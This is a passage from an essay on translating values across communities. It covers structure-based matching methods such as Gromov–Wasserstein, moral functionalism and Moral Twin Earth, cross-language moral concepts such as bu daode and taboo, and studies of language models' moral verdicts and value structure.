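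A related method, fused Gromov–Wasserstein matching, minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − α) Σ M_ij T_ij + α Σ |C_ik − D_jl|² T_ij T_kl

Here M_ij is the penalty for pairing i with j, based on evidence other than the distances, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the structure. For values, M might measure how differently people in the two communities describe i and j, or how differently people who prize them behave. An anchor is the extreme case, in which the penalty rules out every pairing but one for a given value.

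With a perfect square, the structural term is zero for all eight surviving pairings, so M alone determines which one is chosen, however small its weight. If M is based on a poor dictionary, so is the choice between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Users of such a method could check for this dependence on M by rerunning it without M and counting the tied pairings.

### Words, colours and emotions

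Matching without labels has worked well in some fields and badly in others. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie close together. They matched as many as 20,000 words per language using only the distances between words in the same language, then extended the match to other words with a form of Procrustes analysis. The method's first choice was the right translation for 81.7% of test words from English into Spanish and 45.1% from English into Russian. A version of Procrustes analysis that started from 5,000 known translations achieved 81.2% and 51.7%, so the known pairs gave no advantage for Spanish.

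These embeddings came from Wikipedia, which covers similar topics in different languages. On a harder set of embeddings, accuracy fell to 37.6% from English into Spanish and was 18.3% from English into Finnish. Even these figures depended on first rescaling the distances to the same range. The drop for Spanish matters for value research because the language pair was the same and only the data had changed. Two surveys with different questions or respondents could likewise be hard to match, even if the communities organised their values identically.

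The choice of algorithm also matters, because a failed match may mean that the algorithm missed a correspondence that exists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) translated between the lists of numbers that different models produce for whole texts, without using any known matching pairs. For one pair of models, its trained translator picked out the right text from a batch of about 8,000 in 99% of cases. A baseline that used optimal transport, the family of methods that includes Gromov–Wasserstein matching, had a success rate of 0.00.

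The clearest test with human judgments concerns colour. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how different two colours looked, for pairs drawn from a set of 93 colours. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. The researchers also used ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness and calculated distances between the colours with two standard formulas, LAB and RGB. The table compares each of these with the ratings from people with typical vision. Random matching would get about 1% of colours right.

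| Compared with typical vision | Correlation of distances | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 and the LAB formula have similar correlations, but matching by distances identified nearly every colour for one and almost none for the other. A correlation of 0.7 between two value structures would therefore be weak evidence that anyone could translate between them by structure alone. The last row shows that matching can also fail between human groups. People with and without colour blindness can use the same colour words, but the relations between their colours differ too much for the method to match them.

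Emotions are probably a closer comparison for values than colours are, because they are more abstract and people disagree about them more. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, used ratings of 550 short videos on 80 emotions. They divided the human ratings into two sets and calculated how far apart the emotional responses to each pair of videos were in each set. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.86, but matching without labels paired only 16.4% of the videos with themselves in the other set. Between people and Google's Gemini model, the correlation was 0.56 and matching paired 2.4% of the videos correctly.

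Most of the errors between people were near misses. A clip that frightened one group might be matched with a different frightening clip. When Asanuma and colleagues grouped the videos into ten categories, 66% of the human matches and 50.5% of the matches with Gemini fell in the right category, compared with about 18% by chance. Matching a video to a similar one would be good enough for many uses.

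For values, matching by relations may not recover even the broad categories. These are the four poles, and in a regular square the poles cannot be told apart by their relations. Values also provide far fewer distances, which leaves less room for the irregularities that break ties between possible matches. Schwartz's 19 values give 171 distances, compared with 4,278 for 93 colours and about 200 million for embeddings of 20,000 words.

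Nobody appears to have published an attempt to match moral systems in this way. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) lists uses such as comparing networks, translating words, aligning measurements of single cells and predicting the energies of molecules, but none involving values. A first test would be easy to run on existing data. Researchers could remove the names of the 19 values from each of Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, match each group to a pooled map of the other 48, and count how often each value was matched to the one with the same name. If whole groups came out turned or flipped, that would show that the names supply information the relations don't.

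### The same problem in philosophy

Philosophers met this difficulty while trying to explain what moral words mean. According to moral functionalism, a moral term gets its meaning from its role in folk morality, the network of ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, divide this network into three kinds of clauses:

- Input clauses lead from facts described in nonmoral terms to moral verdicts, such as that killing is typically wrong.
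- Internal role clauses connect moral terms to each other, for example that what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs to conduct. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat, for instance, tend to become vegetarians.

Suppose F is one long sentence containing all of these clauses. Replace each moral term in F with a variable, and say that some set of properties fits the result. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. Rightness is then whatever property fills the place where "right" used to stand:

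y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ and F(x₁, …, xₙ)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right". The definition no longer contains moral names, just as Gromov–Wasserstein matching doesn't use labels. It works only if exactly one set of properties fits the pattern. *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, by Robinson, includes this condition with the words "if there is one".

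Michael Smith's permutation problem is that more than one matching may fit the same relations. The eight pairings of the square are an example with four terms. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith illustrated the problem with colour words. Much of what people say about colours relates them to one another, such as that orange lies between red and yellow. Once the names are removed, the remaining pattern may fit the colours in more than one order. Smith thought that moral terms might face the same problem. He accepted defining morality by platitudes, and his own analysis rested on platitudes that any account of moral terms must capture, as Eriksson and Francén (2024) recount in *Platitudes and opacity*. But he objected to removing all the moral vocabulary from them.

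The mathematician Max Newman had raised a more radical objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that people can know the structure of the physical world behind their perceptions but little else about it. Newman replied that unless we say more about the relation, any collection with the right number of members can have any structure, because we can always define a relation that arranges them that way. For example, some relation arranges the port's four poles in a square, but some relation also does this for any four of its shops. Saying only that such a relation exists for the poles therefore tells us nothing about the port except that it has four poles.

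Newman's objection does not apply to value matching as long as researchers specify the relation. The distances come from how people's ratings vary together, which nobody can choose to suit a theory. The objection would apply if researchers could pick a different measure of distance for each community until the structures agreed. Syrota and colleagues face a similar problem in machine learning, where the ordinary distances inside a model depend on how engineers trained it, so they measure distance in the data that both models represent. The permutation problem is harder to solve, because the square has eight symmetries even when everyone agrees on how to measure distance.

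### Facts, feelings and actions as anchors

Moral functionalists can reply to the permutation problem that the Ramsey sentence removes only the moral terms. Words such as "killing", "suffering" and "meat" remain and tie the pattern of relations to the world. Jackson and Pettit grant that relations alone would not be enough. They reject the idea that a word's meaning is fixed by the intention to mean what others mean, because "samenesses and differences underdetermine what the samenesses and differences hold between". Input and output clauses are supposed to supply what is missing.

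The reply works for the square. People show self-transcendence when they nurse a sick stranger and self-enhancement when they compete for a promotion. A half-turn would swap these behaviours, and anyone who watched the two communities for a week could reject it. Schwartz's questionnaire already contains such anchors. A portrait of someone who thinks it important to care for nature describes a goal that people can recognise without the word "universalism". The agreement between the 49 maps therefore never rested on relations alone, and the anchors work only if the portraits mean the same thing in each language.

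However, moral systems disagree about the input clauses. Villagers may call opening the shops on the day of rest wrong, while people in the port call it all right. An AI that used this act as an anchor would mistake the disagreement for a difference in meaning and translate the village's word for "wrong" as "all right" in the port. Robinson gives the example of two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia, one of whom holds human life sacrosanct while the other wants to maximise well-being within certain limits. If their different verdicts give "right" different meanings, they are talking past each other, but intuitively they do disagree.

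Jackson and Pettit offer two answers. The optimistic one is that debate and reflection will bring people's clauses much closer together, forming what they call mature folk morality. The pessimistic one is that several moralities will remain, similar enough for people to have real disagreements on many questions but not all. Robinson doubts the optimistic answer because debate about fundamental moral questions may last as long as humanity does. It could also end in a consensus that people should not have reached, so the optimistic answer needs an account of good moral reasoning. In any case, an AI that has to advise the village and the port today cannot wait for convergence. If the pessimistic answer is right, some of the village's moral terms have no exact counterpart in the port, and the best match would divide each of them between several of the port's terms or leave it unmatched.

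Anchors are therefore safest where people hardly disagree. The village and the port can both accept that nursing a sick stranger shows concern for others, even though they may differ over how much it matters compared with keeping the day of rest. Relying on anchors weakens the claim that relations could replace shared content, because anchors are shared content. But two anchors are far less to agree on than a full list of values and what each requires, and they don't commit either community to the other's priorities.

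Feelings are less reliable anchors than facts. Atari and colleagues treat a quick emotional reaction as one mark of a moral foundation, so disgust, for example, might help to identify purity. But Jackson and Pettit point out that there is no feeling of obligation comparable to the feeling of pain, and that people often feel no pang of conscience when they fail to do what they think they ought to do.

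Actions are easier to observe, but one action can serve several values. Churchgoing, the European Social Survey's example, would show that a villager's motive is either conservation or self-transcendence, but not which. If the village's conservation must match one of those two poles in the port, only four of the eight pairings remain. This rules out the worst error, the half-turn, which matches each pole with its opposite.

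One bad anchor can rotate the whole circle, so a careful developer would collect more anchors than the geometry requires, from different kinds of evidence. If no single pairing fits them all, either an anchor is wrong or the two communities organise their values differently. The AI should not translate between the two value systems until someone has found out which.

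## Translating moral concepts across languages and cultures

If the village and the port spoke different languages, a translator would have to decide whether their words for "wrong" mean the same thing. The translator could look at which acts people apply a word to, or at what people do after applying it. For moral words, these tests often give different translations.

### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment has been adapted into a well-known argument against translating moral words by the acts they apply to. Twin Earth is like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. People there drink it and call it "water", but Putnam held that the word refers to different things on the two planets. A causal theory of reference explains this by holding that a word refers to whatever regulates people's use of it in the right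 way, which on Twin Earth is XYZ.

Richard Boyd and other philosophers extended the causal theory to moral words, so that "good" refers to whichever natural property regulates how people use the word. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Väyrynen critiques their argument step by step in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*.

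People on Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to judge actions, persons and institutions. They normally do what they call right and give it special importance when deciding what to do. But they apply the words to different acts than Earthlings do. Suppose Earthlings call an act good if it maximises overall happiness, while their twins call an act good if they could will it as a universal law. According to the causal theory, "good" then refers to two different properties, just as "water" refers to two different chemicals. If an Earthling says killing one innocent person to save many is good and a twin says it is not, both could be correct. Horgan and Timmons think this conclusion is plainly mistaken, because the two are disagreeing about the same thing. They conclude that the causal theory fails for moral words.

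An AI that matched moral words by the acts they apply to would hide this disagreement. It might translate the Earthling's "good" as "makes people happiest overall". The twin would then hear a prediction about happiness and might well agree with it.

Väyrynen replies that the objection overlooks a condition in Boyd's theory. A word refers to a property only if people's use of the word tends, over time, to make their beliefs about that property more accurate. If the two communities keep reasoning without bias and their uses of "good" converge, Boyd's theory implies that they were talking about the same property all along, which is the result Horgan and Timmons wanted. Boyd treats past disputes over slavery and the divine right of kings this way. If their uses never converge even then, something else must differ between the communities, such as the role of the word, their starting beliefs, or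 the reliability of their reasoning. Väyrynen argues that if one of these differs enough to prevent convergence, it is no longer obvious that the communities mean the same thing by "good".

This may rescue Boyd's theory, but it doesn't help a translator much, because nobody can observe where centuries of unbiased reasoning would lead, while a word's role is easier to observe. Väyrynen also accepts that the intuition behind Moral Twin Earth depends heavily on "good" having the same practical role on both planets, so both sides agree that a shared role matters.

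### The role of "ought" in deciding what to do

In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001), Ralph Wedgwood argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning gives the term its meaning and determines what it refers to. Sinclair (2017) explains Wedgwood's proposed rule for "better thing to do, all things considered" in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*. Under this rule, anyone who accepts that x is a better thing for them to do than y is committed to intending to do x rather than y, if they do either.

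Suppose a villager accepts that closing her shop on the day of rest is, all things considered, better than opening it. By Wedgwood's rule, if she is rational, she will intend to close it. The rule doesn't mention tradition, happiness or any particular act, so a port resident who thinks it better to open the shop can follow the same rule. Their words for "better" therefore translate each other even though the two people disagree.

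In a later book, *The Nature of Normativity*, Wedgwood gives a similar account of "ought". To believe that one ought to do something is to be rationally committed to making it part of one's ideal plan. He adds that anyone who makes such judgments must have a general disposition to intend what they judge they ought to do. McPherson, in *Unnatural Normativity?*, doubts this. He imagines Hera, who understands "ought" but wants to become less rational, so she trains herself out of this disposition. She still seems to have the concept, because she can correctly judge that she has become less rational by ignoring what she ought to do. If McPherson is right, a translator should identify a word's role from how a community generally uses it, since one speaker may understand the word without acting on it.

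Sinclair accepts that roles identify moral concepts but denies that they can also explain what those concepts refer to, as Wedgwood wants. The concept of green has links to the world, such as seeing something green, which help to explain what it refers to. Wedgwood's rule only links a judgment to an intention, and both are in the person's head. Someone could follow the rule without being sensitive to any property in the world. Sinclair concludes that moral concepts with such roles express motivating states, not beliefs about a moral reality. On his view, the Earthling and the twin disagree because they have opposed attitudes to the killing.

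Wedgwood and Sinclair disagree about whether anything in the world makes moral judgments true, but both would translate "ought" as a word that guides decisions in the same way, so a translator can leave their dispute open. Moral functionalism also relies on beliefs about which acts are wrong, and Horgan and Timmons later extended the Moral Twin Earth objection to it.

### Rival concepts with the same role

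Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks whether two communities could have words that play the same role but are true of different acts. He limits the question to words for what someone ought to do, all things considered. If any words have no content beyond their role, these should.

In his example, another community is about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. Outsiders object that the community ought not to do it. The community agrees that it ought not to in the outsiders' sense, but replies that it ought* to, where "ought*" is the community's own word. Each side is right about what its own word applies to, and both know it. The outsiders may still feel that the community has missed something.

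If such a community is impossible, a word's role must determine which acts it is true of. Eklund argues that this would refute the causal theory and Frank Jackson's version of moral functionalism, because both allow words with the same role to refer to different things. If the community is possible, there may be a further question about whose word should guide action, but neither side can state it neutrally, because "should" already belongs to one of the two languages. If there is no further question, knowing what one ought to do settles less than people thought, because somebody else's "ought*" could guide action just as well.

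In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) writes that two communities might know everything about the properties their moral words refer to and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. The facts about each word would be settled, but "the problem of what to do is the same." Eklund has argued that a challenge in Clarke-Doane's earlier work is in effect the one Eklund raised in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). That book starts from the idea that people's concepts for valuing things depend on history and could have been different.

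Eklund also argues that the most ambitious kind of moral realist has to say that role fixes what normative words apply to. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that this claim does nothing to secure that kind of realism. Whoever is right, an AI could translate "ought*" in two ways. Translating it as "ought" shows the conflict between the communities, but may suggest that one of them has made a factual error. Translating it as "what they call ought" avoids that suggestion, but can make the conflict look like a difference in vocabulary. When one decision affects both communities, "ought" is the better translation, with a note on how each community applies the word. For example, a shared market cannot be both open and closed, so a translation should make clear that the communities are in conflict over whether to open it.

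### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Philosophers call words like "ought" and "good" thin because they evaluate things without describing them in much detail. Thick words like "honourable" do both. Calling somebody honourable usually praises them, but only on certain grounds, such as keeping their word or defending their family's name.

A port resident could learn exactly which acts the villagers call honourable and still think some of those acts are foolish. If an AI translates "honourable" as "admirable", port residents will hear the villagers' praise but not the grounds for it. Translating it as "protective of the family's reputation" gives the grounds but leaves out the praise. Väyrynen (2022), in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, notes that philosophers disagree about how much of a role, if any, thick concepts such as tactful, kind and chaste have in practical reasoning.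 Many English speakers can use "chaste" accurately without admiring chastity, so the concept's role can differ even among speakers of one language.

The distances between concepts can show when a thick word has no exact counterpart. Suppose that in the village, honour is 0.3 from integrity and 0.3 from reputation. In the port, integrity and reputation are 1.4 apart, because people there think good people often have bad reputations. Any word an AI tries as a translation of "honour" must have distances from integrity and reputation that add up to at least 1.4, since no route between two points is shorter than the straight line, so at least one of those distances must be 0.7 or more. No word in the port can be 0.3 from both, so no structure-preserving mapping can match all three concepts.

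Alasdair MacIntyre argued in his 1988 book *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* that the moral language of a tradition depends on the beliefs and practices of the people who use it, and that some of it cannot be translated into the language of a rival tradition. His earlier book *After Virtue* gives the example of English sailors in Polynesia who learned that men and women could not eat together because it was taboo. The sailors could find out little about what the word meant. Calling something taboo gave a particular kind of reason for prohibiting it, rather than just stating that it was prohibited, and the sailors had no such reason in their own morality.

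One objection, associated with Donald Davidson, is that anyone who can tell that a concept is untranslatable must understand it, and so should be able to translate it. MacIntyre answers that a person can learn another community's language as a "second first language", by living in that community as a child does. Someone who knows both languages this way can understand a concept in one and see that the other has no way to express it. English speakers eventually borrowed the word "taboo", but in everyday English it now often means little more than "forbidden", so a borrowed word can lose its original role.

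### "Immoral" in Chinese and English

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel and colleagues compared how Westerners use "immoral" with how Chinese people use its standard translation, *bu daode*. Chinese participants tended to use *bu daode* for uncivilised behaviour, while Westerners linked "immoral" more closely to harm. The examples of behaviour came from ordinary people, so the researchers did not decide in advance what counts as immoral. Two studies, with 609 and 480 participants, examined which behaviours people in each culture call immoral. A third, with 443, examined whether those behaviours were better described as particularly harmful or particularly uncivilised.

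In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Vilius Dranseika, Renatas Berniūnas and Vytis Silius compared behaviour that Americans consider typically immoral with behaviour they consider typically uncultured. They made the same comparison in mainland China with *bu daode* and *bu wenming* (uncultured). The two kinds of behaviour differed much more in American English than in Mandarin.

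This result is relevant to structure-preserving mappings. The dictionary translations of "immoral" and "uncultured" are *bu daode* and *bu wenming*, but this pairing does not preserve the distance in meaning between the two English words. If the Western concept of immorality gets part of its meaning from its contrast with bad manners, *bu daode* lacks some of that meaning.

Moral Twin Earth is a reason not to conclude too much from differences in which acts people call immoral. Earthlings and their twins also call different acts good, but Horgan and Timmons think they mean the same thing by the word. The two Chinese–Western comparisons measured which behaviour people apply a word to, not what follows from applying it. If a Chinese speaker who calls an act *bu daode* thereby concludes that she shouldn't do it, the word has much the same role as "immoral", and the cultures disagree about which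 acts it applies to. If the word only marks the act as unrefined, "immoral" is a poor translation. Researchers could test this by asking people whether a *bu daode* act might still be the right thing to do, and whether they would feel guilt or only embarrassment afterwards.

An AI that translates a Chinese user's complaint about queue-jumping as an accusation of immorality may make it sound harsher than the user intended. Surveys that ask people in many countries how immoral an act is have the same problem, and ordinary checks of a translated questionnaire may miss it.

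### Comparisons across many languages

Larger studies suggest that this problem is common. In 2020, Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, using word embeddings to check whether dictionary translations had similar relations to neighbouring words in each language. Words for numbers, quantities and kinship matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. If words for common actions match poorly, a developer has reason to expect the same of moral words, which people cannot learn by pointing at objects.

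Languages also matched better when they were historically related, or when their speakers lived closer together or had more similar cultures. Translation by relations is therefore likely to work worst between distant cultures, where people need it most.

In 2019, the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues studied emotion words in 2,474 languages, using cases in which one word covers two concepts. One Persian word, for example, covers both grief and regret, while a word in a dialect of Dargwa, spoken in the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. Such links suggest which emotions speakers consider similar. The networks of links among 24 emotion concepts varied considerably between language families, especially between families far apart geographically. But all the families distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant and how physically arousing they are.

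Emotion words share a few broad dimensions across languages but differ in detail, so they are of limited use for working out what moral words mean. A translator who identifies a moral word by the feeling that goes with it can probably tell approval from disapproval, but may confuse guilt with a similar feeling such as shame.

### Language models that change their verdicts

Researchers can test whether a multilingual language model's moral judgments depend on language by giving it the same dilemma in several languages. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, found that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 resolved some dilemmas differently depending on the language of the prompt. GPT-4 was the most consistent, and the models reasoned worst in Hindi and Swahili. Newer models also change their verdicts with language.

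Such a change could come from a bad translation of the dilemma. To guard against this, Agarwal and colleagues translated the dilemmas by machine, translated them back into English and inspected the results. Back-translation detects when a sentence has lost its meaning, but it would not detect the difference that Buchtel and colleagues found. "Immoral" becomes *bu daode* and then "immoral" again, even if Chinese and English speakers use the words differently.

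People can also reach a different moral verdict without having a different moral concept. Agarwal and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to make more practical choices when they face a dilemma in a foreign language than in their native one, apparently because the foreign words stir less emotion, and that the effect is weaker in those who know the foreign language better. Switching languages presumably doesn't change people's idea of wrongness.

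#### Separating the question from the reasoning

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story in English but supported them when it read the Chinese translation. The model also reasoned in the language of the story, so either the input language or the reasoning language could have caused the change.

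Li and colleagues therefore varied the two languages separately. The invented figures below illustrate the method. Each is the share of storytellers a model judges to be in the wrong.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40% | 32% |
| Story in Chinese | 37% | 30% |

A standard test compares only 40% with 30%. To find the effect of the reasoning language, Li and colleagues compare the figures within each row and average the sizes of the differences:

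(|32 − 40| + |30 − 37|) / 2 = 7.5 percentage points

For the language of the story, they compare the figures within each column:

(|37 − 40| + |30 − 32|) / 2 = 2.5 percentage points

The study tested nine models in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using 847 English dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Changing the reasoning language shifted the results by 7.2 points on average, and changing the story language shifted them by 3.5.

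This design deals with translation error better than back-translation does. When only the reasoning language changes, the model reads the same story both times, so a mistranslated story cannot by itself produce the 7.2 points, though it could contribute to the 3.5. Li and colleagues had two bilingual speakers check samples of the translations. They also repeated the experiment with a different translator, Google Translate, and the reasoning language again had the larger effect.

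The cause of the larger effect is less certain. To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, so in the main experiment its assigned identity changed along with its language. The model's written reasoning also may not reflect everything it computes. Even so, if a developer translates only the user's question and lets the model reason in English, some verdicts will probably differ from those it would reach by reasoning in the user's language.

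The experiment also revealed a problem with the moral category "authority", which meant mostly family authority in the Reddit stories and mostly institutional authority in the Chinese ones. Li and colleagues split the category using the Confucian distinction between *xiào* (devotion to parents) and *zhōng* (loyalty to institutions), which consistently improved their predictions of the verdicts. Some of the improvement reflects the different subjects of the two collections, but the result still shows how one English term can combine concerns that another tradition names separately.

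#### Using judgments from each language

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared the moral verdicts of 13 open models with human verdicts in six languages. A model might do best in English only because the human verdicts came from English speakers, so the researchers used one set of verdicts of English origin, one of Chinese origin, and a third, UniMoral, in which native speakers of each language supplied their own.

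English speakers' answers did favour English. But on the Chinese collection the models scored highest in Russian, and slightly higher in English than in Chinese. On UniMoral, the scores (out of 1) were:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the answers can be the main reason for the English advantage. Their conclusion depends on what "native" means. They describe UniMoral as natively available in all six languages, but *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists it among benchmarks that translate English scenarios directly. If that is correct, the Hindi speakers gave their own judgments, but about translated scenarios that were not written for them.

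The low scores also do not show that the models apply a distinctively Hindi or Arabic morality. If half the right answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.33 on this measure, so a score of 0.32 looks more like a failure to do the task. Farid and colleagues analysed the best-performing model's explanations and found that reasoning about consequences dominated in five of the six languages, with duty more prominent only in Hindi. The model seems to have applied much the same moral outlook in most languages, with varying competence.

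Translation affected their measurements too. To find out which moral concerns influenced the verdicts, they counted moral words with a dictionary they had translated from English. Words related to authority made a verdict of "permissible" more likely in Spanish and Arabic but less likely in English, Russian and Chinese. The models may have weighed authority differently, or the translated lists may have covered different concepts.

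#### Adapting the scenarios

A story set at Thanksgiving still describes an American situation after it is translated into Korean. To address this problem, Lee and colleagues had a language model adapt a collection of English dilemmas to Chinese-, Hindi-, Korean-, Malay- and Spanish-speaking cultures, and native speakers then revised the results. For instance, Amazon could become the Korean company Naver. The adapted stories should be less foreign to readers than direct translations, though they were not originally written in each language.

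Each dilemma comes with a description of a character and their values, and the model has to judge from the character's point of view. The right answer therefore depends on the stated values, not on what most people in the culture believe. Even so, three small models scored 11 to 16 points lower (out of 100) in Korean, Hindi and Malay than in English, Chinese and Spanish. Because the stories had been adapted and the values supplied, this gap is good evidence that the models were worse at applying values in some languages, though larger models might do better.

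Adapting a dilemma to another culture makes verdicts harder to compare. If the Korean version replaces Amazon with Naver, it is no longer the same dilemma as the English one, and a different verdict may be a reasonable response to a different situation. Exact translation reduces this problem, but adaptation makes it easier to tell whether a model understands the culture. Researchers who want to know whether a moral word keeps its role across languages need both kinds of translation, along with native speakers who can say what they would do after accepting each verdict.

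### What survives translation

The thinnest moral concepts, such as "ought" and "better", most plausibly keep the same role across languages. Any community that deliberates needs some way to express that one option is better than another, all things considered, and that expression can translate "ought" or "better" even if the community applies it to very different acts. This claim rests on philosophical argument rather than a survey of languages, and Eklund's rival concepts show that two concepts might share a role without being true of the same acts.

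"Immoral" and the Chinese *bu daode* probably overlap only partly in how people use them, as do thick words such as "honour" when communities with different values use them. An AI can start with the usual translation, but it should add what the translation leaves out, such as whether the speaker is objecting to harm or to bad manners. A broad category may also need more than one counterpart, as authority did.

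The sailors' English had no equivalent for "taboo". When a concept has no equivalent in the other language, an AI should keep the original word and explain the beliefs behind it. If the villagers object to trade on the day of rest because they believe the day itself is sacred, the AI can tell people in the port that the villagers think the shops should close. To convey why, it must describe the villagers' beliefs about the day, because calling the objection "tradition" would make a sacred duty sound like a habit.

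## Measuring value structure in language models

To explain to people in the port why the villagers object, an AI would need an accurate picture of how the villagers' values relate to one another. Researchers have looked for such a picture in language models by giving the models questionnaires, asking them to rank moral statements and examining their internal workings. The results bear on three separate claims.

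One claim is that a model can correctly describe the relations between values, for example that opening the shops on the day of rest serves openness at the expense of conservation. Another is that it reproduces these relations when it simulates people. If it answers a questionnaire as 300 different villagers, those who rate tradition high will tend to rate stimulation low. The most demanding claim is that it acts on the relations, so that when it draws up a trading plan for the village, it treats added novelty as a likely loss for tradition even if nobody has mentioned values. An AI that just explains disagreements may need only the first ability, but one that makes decisions for people also has to act on the relations.

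*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), which tests whether models can name the main value expressed in short Russian texts, makes a similar distinction. It argues that researchers should establish that a model can recognise a value before asking whether it endorses or follows that value. So far, researchers have mostly tested value structure in models that are role-playing as people.

### Three hundred questionnaires per prompt

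Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six language models the PVQ-RR, the questionnaire behind the map of 49 cultural groups. Each model answered all 57 questions in one session, and the researchers treated each session as one respondent. They ran five prompts 300 times each, at two temperatures. (Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time.)

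The plain prompt contained only the instructions. Three others told the model to answer as a particular person: one gave a title and surname, one gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, and one gave a character description of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier. The last prompt, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, told the model to answer as a person who emphasises one value, for example "obeying all rules and laws". (This is unrelated to the anchors that pair values in two moral systems.) The value anchor's wording came from a different questionnaire, so it did not repeat the portraits that the model then rated.

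For each model, prompt and temperature, the researchers correlated the values across the 300 sessions, drew a map and used Procrustes analysis to fit it to the human map. The squared difference remaining after fitting is 0 if the maps have the same shape and 1 if they have nothing in common.

| Prompt | Difference from the human map |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
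| Title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Character written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| One value emphasised | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Even a meaningless map will fit a little, because Procrustes analysis turns it to its best position first. If n points lie evenly around a circle and another n points lie scattered at random, the average difference after fitting is

1 − 3 / (2(n − 1))

which is about 0.92 for 19 values. GPT-4 scored exactly 0.92 with the plain prompt at temperature 0, so its map was no closer to the human one than a random map would be. With one value emphasised, its difference fell to 0.23.

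The models' average ratings usually resembled human ones too. When the researchers emphasised one value, the models' order of the 19 values correlated with the human order at 0.75 to 0.85. They emphasised each value in turn, so the emphasis cannot easily explain why caring for close others came out near the top and power at the bottom. Without a role to play, GPT-4 gave a very different order, with obedience to rules first (16th for people) and caring for close others 18th (first for people).

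### What the prompts supplied

When a prompt emphasised one value, the models rated that value highest, its neighbours on Schwartz's circle almost as high, and other values lower the farther away they were. In five of the six models, the ratings formed a smooth wave around the circle.

A wave like this is enough to produce a circular map. Suppose value i sits at angle θᵢ on the circle and the prompt emphasises the value at angle θₖ. Let the model rate value i at cos(θᵢ − θₖ) above or below its average. If the emphasised values are evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values i and j across all the sessions is

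r = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

Putting this into the distance formula, √(2(1−r)), gives 2 sin(|θᵢ − θⱼ|/2), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1, so the map will be a perfect circle.

The four poles show what part of this comes from the model. Here are invented ratings from four sessions, each emphasising a different pole.

| Emphasised pole | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
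|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Openness | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Conservation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Neighbouring poles correlate at 0 and opposite poles at −1, which gives the same square as the answers of the four invented survey respondents. But if the model had only raised the emphasised pole to 6 and left the other poles at 4, every pair would correlate at −0.33, so no pole would have an opposite.

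Rozen and colleagues say that the human pattern emerged "organically" and suggest that models have an implicit understanding of value structure. The results support that suggestion, because the models determined which other values should rise or fall with the one emphasised in the prompt. But the researchers' prompts spread the respondents' priorities evenly around the circle, so that part of the pattern did not emerge organically.

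It is also unclear what that understanding consists of. The models may have learned which values are neighbours from books and papers about Schwartz's theory. They may also have relied on the wording, since "obeying all rules and laws" is close in meaning to any portrait of a rule-follower. A harder test would emphasise a value outside the theory, such as thrift or family honour, and compare the models' ratings with those of people who hold that value.

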